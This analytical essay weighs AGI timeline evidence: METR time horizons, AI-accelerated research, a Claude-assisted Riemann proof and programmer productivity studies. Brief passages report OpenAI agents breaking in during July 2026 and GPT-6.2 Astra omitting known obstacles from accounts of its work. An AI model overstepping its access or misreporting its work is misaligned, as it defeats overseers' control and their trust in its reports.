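Narayanan and Kapoor offer two predictions as a test. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not be meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. This second prediction is narrow. In one study, participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity after talking to an AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this weak evidence because people often donate willingly. By the same reasoning,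 an AI could sell far more than any salesperson without disproving their prediction, as long as the customers wanted what they bought.

Suleyman also wants people in charge, mainly because he thinks AI should serve people however capable it becomes. He expects AI to do most professional computer work by 2027, so his argument can't rely on AI being weak. Schmidt has described human direction as more of a temporary need. In The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*, a podcast transcript, he says the best programmers will become more valuable because AI systems "need to be controlled by humans at the moment". By that reasoning, those programmers could lose their advantage once the systems no longer need human control.

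The proposal to keep AI as a tool matters most if AGI is near, since nobody has to restrain a system that can't act by itself. But the proposal may be hard to sustain. A company that lets its agents act without approval will usually work faster than one that checks every step, and its competitors may feel forced to copy it. Checking can also become a formality, since someone who has to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

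Professional rules can help with this. Doctors face malpractice claims if they hand their decisions to a chatbot, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such safeguards prevent most irresponsible use in medicine. They list transcription among doctors' main uses of AI. In a 2024 American survey, about 12% of doctors said they used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. But many jobs have no equivalent of a malpractice claim, and people in those jobs will face more pressure to skip the checking.

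In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it didn't seem particularly hard to control AI without solving alignment, the problem of making a system's own aims match what people intend. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 count against that. They could reply that better security would have stopped the agents without any advance in alignment, but one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to provide that security.

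Their main policy advice is to make society more resilient to accidents and attacks that nobody predicted. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan put it as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence and alignment only one part of a broad set. According to the LessWrong reply, their policies may be right for the opposite reason. Because AI is *not* normal, the West can't risk slowing down its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking.

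They also oppose drastic measures motivated by fear of superintelligence, such as keeping powerful models in very few hands. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, adds that this argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A government could therefore accept the normal technology view and still regulate AI quite heavily.

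### Dropping AGI as the goal of research

The proposal that conflicts most directly with the AI companies' plans comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The sixteen authors, who work at universities, companies and non-profits, describe six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People assume they agree on a goal because they all use the same word for it.
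- Researchers can't properly test claims about something so poorly defined.
- A definition can look purely technical even though someone had to decide which abilities are valuable.
- Money, luck and fashion can determine what researchers work on, whether or not it deserves the attention.
- Developers who promise a system that does everything can put off deciding what it should do.
- The people who will use the technology, and experts in other fields, have little say in its purpose.

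Researchers neglected neural networks for decades for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while the industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that today's concentration on AGI could be a similar mistake. They want researchers to set many specific goals, involve more people in choosing them, and try more approaches. They also want computing power, most of which now goes towards AGI, to be shared more evenly.

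The case for putting practical uses first includes no prediction of when AGI will arrive, and most of it would still apply if AGI were a year away. Researchers would still have to decide whom AGI should benefit and how to tell whether it did. The proposal to spread resources over many goals depends more on the date. If one more year of concentrated work would produce a system that could cure most diseases, spreading the money would do great harm by delaying those cures.

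The best reply is that a vague goal can still be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a version of this reply in which researchers keep AGI as the goal but define it better. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin's group admits it can't rule out such a solution. But it points out that people often choose AGI because they want one grand vision for the field, which makes it hard to pursue many goals. The group also thinks the word "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it.

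Medicine seems to support the reply. The critics give health as an example of an idea that depends on values, yet doctors have made a lot of progress without agreeing on exactly what health is. They did this by testing treatments against narrower measures, such as how many patients were alive after five years. AI researchers could likewise treat AGI as a general aim and use specific tests to measure progress towards it. If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would make it supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI.

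Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that too much money and computing power go to one approach is harder to answer. François Chollet and Ilya Sutskever make much the same complaint, but both want to build very general AI. A funder who agreed could pay for several routes to AGI without giving up the goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would also fund work that has nothing to do with AGI.

Critics also object to the political effects of making AGI the goal. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes its arrival seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. Amodei called powerful AI inevitable, but in 2026 he and more than a thousand employees of AI companies also cited the prospect of it when asking for government action, so expecting AGI can also lead people to demand regulation. However, the laws they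 want are mostly about future models and largely don't address AI Now's complaint about existing AI.

Newport's argument in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* relies on superintelligence being far away. He says that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that it would take many more key innovations. He dismisses the idea that models will get there by programming better versions of themselves, calling it a story Silicon Valley has told since the 1960s. His case would be much weaker if AI systems did learn to improve themselves. Even then, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could object that a few companies had chosen the goal for everyone else.

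## What the capability evidence says about the dates

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people treated it as a test of whether AGI was close. It seemed to fail that test, and within weeks the press was describing a retreat from predictions that AGI was near. Measurements from the time were more mixed, and later models have made the retreat look premature.

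### What people expected of GPT-5

Some of the disappointment had little to do with GPT-5's abilities. Users found it colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that Altman said the company had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Outsiders couldn't check this, but GPT-5 was unlikely to be the best model OpenAI could build, because the company had to be able to afford to run it for 700 million people a week.

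Goldman reports that Ben Goertzel called GPT-5 impressive but said it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience. Earlier LLMs had the same gaps. These gaps are a reason to doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI, but they don't show that progress had slowed in 2025.

The best evidence on the speed of progress came from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best, xAI's Grok 4. At an 80% success rate, the record rose from 20 minutes to 25.

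In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach time horizons of 8 hours by then, because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. He calculated that progress had still sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days during 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically.

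GPT-5 also fell behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. A reader of tdo's post called the 25-minute result strong evidence against the scenario's faster curve, which had the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. Another reader pointed to SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Models needed to score 85% by the end of August to stay on the scenario's path, but the best score was about 75%.

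GPT-5 was therefore a good reason to stop expecting AGI in 2025 and to doubt the fastest forecasts for 2027. It gave people who expected AGI around 2030 almost no reason to choose a later date.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon because benchmark scores said little about what a model could do in practice. METR calculates it in four steps:

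1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, or uses an estimate if it has no reliable times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the length of the task, *t*:

   p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

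4. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%. The 50% horizon is *h*, and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

The value β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's first two results, 137 minutes and 25 minutes, imply a β of about 0.8. The resulting curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Because the decline is gradual, the model can sometimes do a day's work and still fail at a ten-minute task.

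A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

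The people who set the times were new to each task, so an employee who already knows the code might need far less time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Horizons after GPT-5

In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

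| Model | First result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min, later 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min, later 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | Above 16 h, where METR considers its results unreliable |

The new tasks also made the GPT-5 launch look less disappointing. METR's results for GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 came out 112 days apart. The original figures imply that horizons were doubling every 195 days over that period, close to the long-run trend, while the January figures imply a doubling every 136 days.

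The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. In the January data, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast she had made on 14 January, before seeing results for Opus 4.6. Her median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

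The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. None of its tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

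The choice of curve can make a better model look worse. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it.

These problems affect the estimated time horizons more than the rate at which they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

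By early 2026 the *AI 2027* curve looked much more plausible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the level the curve had predicted for the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks. But the reader who dismissed the curve in August 2025 had doubted that any model could improve on GPT-5 eightfold by the end of that year, and one did so only a few months after the year ended.

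### From time horizons to dates

Suppose that models had to be able to do a month's work, about 167 hours, before they could run research projects by themselves. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times.

With a doubling every 89 days, this would take about 11 months, until January 2027. With a doubling every 210 days, the historical rate ryan_greenblatt uses, it would take about 26 months, until April 2028.

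An error in the starting point matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, models would need about 4.5 doublings instead of 3.8. That would add about two months at the fast rate and five at the slow rate. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the fast rate will last.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the AI forum GreaterWrong, argues that the recent growth in AI time horizons, about tenfold a year or one doubling every 110 days, will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total spending. Even so, the post gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

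A 50% success rate is also a low standard for replacing an employee. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours, about 5.4 doublings short of 167 hours. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027 at the fast rate and about June 2029 at the slow one. This range overlaps with the AGI dates of Amodei, Legg and Hassabis, but it is a forecast for well-specified computer tasks, and most definitions of AGI require much more.

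Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That may be true, but people who share the graph often go further and suggest that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. The calculation above can't support that, because it covers only work that a computer can mark.

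### Progress across other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It is a useful check on METR's results because it doesn't depend on timing people. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of OpenAI's research, Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year.

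OpenAI's period begins in the month it released GPT-5. If the launch had started a plateau, the index should have risen more slowly afterwards.

Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points, every 111 days. Both are slower than METR's 89 days but much faster than its long-run trend. The two measures aren't fully independent evidence, because the rule comes from METR's data and both measures favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. thezvi also notes that Epoch's benchmark reviews found severe problems with some common benchmarks.

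### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Past trends would be a poor guide if AI had started to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at whether this has happened. Between August and October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

The doubled pace that METR reported applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, a very uncertain estimate.

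If AGI were four years away at the old pace, it would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and 16 months at three times. It could arrive sooner still if better models kept increasing the pace.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it measures easily checked tasks, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same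 amount.

The acceleration is much clearer in unreleased models than in public ones. thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in speed. Altman's remark that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 suggests that judgements in August 2025 also missed progress in unreleased models.

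Naam is less convinced that AI caused the acceleration. He thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out other inputs, such as staff or computing power for experiments.

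### How agents perform on real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has more detailed figures on tasks that its researchers gave to agents. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

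By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. Spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the models improve.

Naam uses the success rates to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. On real work inside an AI company, he puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible tasks. Horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

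A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 89 days, they would reach today's benchmark horizons in about 15 months. If they grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, as Naam argues, the gap will keep widening and the dates in the previous calculations will be much too early.

The result depends partly on his choice of 80%. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from the benchmark trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, particularly at 80%, where the horizon is far shorter than any task in the two groups. But they suggest that agents became much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable at easy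 ones.

OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If people give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found its newest models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, so anyone who relied on those descriptions would overestimate what the agents had achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

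In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original graph as four months, but METR's own figure in March 2025 was about seven months.

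METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and its employees found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On designing evaluations, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though nobody would use the results yet. Choosing what to study is part of the "research taste" that Anthropic said Claude lacked, so the evaluation-design test is more relevant to fully automated AI research than another coding score.

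### The Riemann hypothesis

Low reliability matters much less when a computer can reject every wrong answer. A system that finds a correct proof after 999 failed attempts has still succeeded. This may be why AI's most impressive result of 2026 came in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with an internal version of Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The original had about 17 million lines. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi.

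International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but experts must also check that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions. The day after the release, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs on an exported copy to prevent interference from any malicious code in the original files.

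The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says that his argument also proves a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award him its $1 million prize, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the proof. But mathematicians can be confident it is correct before they understand why it works.

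Anthropic listed its shares the same week, so it had an interest in the publicity, but the checking programs' results don't depend on its motives.

Goertzel complained to Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. After the Riemann proof, it is hard to say the same of all current AI. The research wasn't fully autonomous, since Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but he also said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

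How much closer the proof brings AGI depends on the definition. It surely counts as the kind of invention Altman looks for, while Legg would require such feats only for full AGI. It provides very little evidence about AI's ability to do the paid work in OpenAI's charter. METR would struggle to add the proof to its graph, because nobody knows how long an unaided person would have needed to find it.

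### How forecasters changed their minds

Whether *AI 2027* was too fast still depends on what is measured. In August 2025, models were behind the scenario's predictions on SWE-bench and METR's tasks. By November 2026, thezvi considered Anthropic's doubled pace of research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that models can complete inside AI companies by more than 100 times. All three comparisons can be correct, because the scenario made separate predictions about test scores, research speed and useful work.

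METR's report on Anthropic surprised even some people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. After reading the report, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. His estimate assumes that the hardest parts of research will be no slower to automate than the parts AI already does.

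Eli Lifland, whose median date for automated AI research moved to 2027 after the report, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report, also quotes him as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. That is much more alarming than his median date, but the quotation gives no probability, and someone can reasonably worry about an event they think is unlikely if it would be bad enough.

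Before that, the authors had moved their dates later, after AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than their scenario required. They moved them earlier again during 2026. Newspapers and websites don't always report the latest dates. Taylor Voss's 2026 article about Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, still had AGI in 2034 in its headline. That forecast was outdated, and Lifland's 2027 forecast was for the automation of AI research rather than AGI, so the seven-year gap between them doesn't mean the team was divided.

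## Whether more capable models have produced more useful work

In August 2025 the best models could complete about half of the two-hour programming tasks in METR's tests. By February 2026 METR estimated that the best model could complete about half of tasks that were about 12 hours long, though that figure was very uncertain. People who want to prioritize practical uses argue that deployment lags far behind capability. If they are right, useful work should have increased much less than these results suggest. Most of the good evidence comes from software development, because programmers adopted AI earlier than most other workers and their tools record nearly everything they do.

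### Trials with experienced programmers

The most careful early test came out in July 2025, a month before GPT-5. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for METR. The programmers chose real tasks from large, mature open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer had worked on their project for about five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

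Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. So if a task took 119 minutes with AI, the programmer thought it would have taken about 149 minutes without it, whereas the trial suggests 100. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at estimating. Outside experts were even further off, with economists expecting AI to save 39% of the time and machine learning researchers 38%.

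Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, which may explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, perhaps because a model is little help to someone who already knows what to change.

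In a separate preliminary test, Becker and colleagues found that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but typically left out documentation or tests, or ignored the project's style rules. This may explain how models can do well on benchmarks and still slow people down. Automatic grading usually checks only whether the code works, while the people who run a large project have to maintain it for years.

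The trial was small, and its confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been slight. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI might help much more with new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is better evidence that self-reports of time saved can be wrong, even from people who have used AI for months.

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that 57 programmers, including 10 from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original ten an estimated 18% less time, compared with 19% more in the first trial. They took the newcomers 4% less. Both of the new confidence intervals included zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. This is probably a misreading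 of METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which looks like a slowdown.

METR doesn't trust the new figures, because programmers had become so reluctant to work without AI that the trial didn't work properly. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

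Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, it saves 25% overall. But if the programmer submits only the tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. And some programmers struggled to report how long a task took, because they had worked on something else while an agent was running.

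METR concluded that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its late 2025 trial was very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its author deliberately favoured high values to see how much the tasks and people missing from the trial might matter.

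People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI had raised the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. It makes sense for value to rise less than speed, since someone who can now write three programs instead of one would probably have written the most useful one anyway.

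The respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. METR was then running its first trial, in which a different group of people believed AI was helping them while it slowed them down. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Their caution seems justified, and the figure of three times is probably too high.

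### A company that doubled its output

Some researchers have avoided the problem of self-reports by following programmers' records for years. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it means adding the changes to the product. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

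The average active programmer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could explain part of this increase, so the researchers compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up over months of use.

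Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Productive programmers may use AI more because they have more to do, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

Programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall. But the increase in bug fixes may not be good news, because the researchers couldn't tell whether programmers were repairing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

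The company struggled to check all this work. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the job:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

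Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody at the company understands. *Vibe Coding* describes worse results from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams' data. By May 2026, review times, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output across 22,000 programmers.

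The company He and colleagues studied was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, where all the projects were mature. He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

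### From code to software that people use

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that programmers talk of doing in minutes what used to take a day. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) checked how much of that speed reaches finished software. They combined Microsoft's records of AI use with public data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many programmers who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption might have been using it privately.

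The table gives their estimates for programmers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 |

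More capable tools led to more finished software. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three tools together raised them by 30%. But the three tools also raised commits by 180%, and each extra release came with a very large amount of extra code.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Total use could also stay flat if people switched to apps that suited them better, but Demirer and colleagues found little sign of that.

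Their data leave out most software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be especially useful. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents. A hospital that writes its own scheduling program might save a lot of money without adding anything to an app store.

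### Why faster coding speeds up a project so little

Suppose a software project takes 100 days, of which 30 go on writing code and 70 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes coding three times faster, the coding takes 10 days, but the rest still takes 70. The project now takes 80 days, so it is

100 / 80 = 1.25 times faster.

If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would cut the project to 70 days, making it only 1.43 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which also limits how much AI can speed up AI research.

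AI can also add work elsewhere. Suppose 10 of the 70 days were spent reviewing code, and AI produces so much more code that reviewing it takes 20. The project then takes 90 days, so tripling the speed of coding has made it only 1.11 times faster. A company can get the extra 10 days back by letting changes through without human review, but this adds risk.

The example matches the GitHub results quite well. If coding made up about 36% of the work, and 2.8 times as many commits meant that coding was 2.8 times faster, releases would rise by 30%. The match is only rough, because a programmer can make more commits without getting more done.

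Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which extra code can partly replace human effort at the next stage. An elasticity of substitution describes how easily it can do so. At zero it can't do so at all, and higher values make it easier. They estimate 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort start with equal weight in the model, and AI multiplies the amount of code by *x* while human effort stays the same, then output is multiplied by

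(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Tripling the amount of code increases output by 24%, while an unlimited amount would increase it by only 26%. A model that is better only at writing code therefore adds almost nothing to output after the first tripling.

A model that can do more kinds of work helps much more. If AI also tripled the speed of another 30 days of work in the 100-day project, such as testing and reviewing, the project would take 60 days, making it 1.67 times as fast. So someone can accept all the evidence about bottlenecks and still expect large gains from more general models.

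### Pilots, profits and adoption

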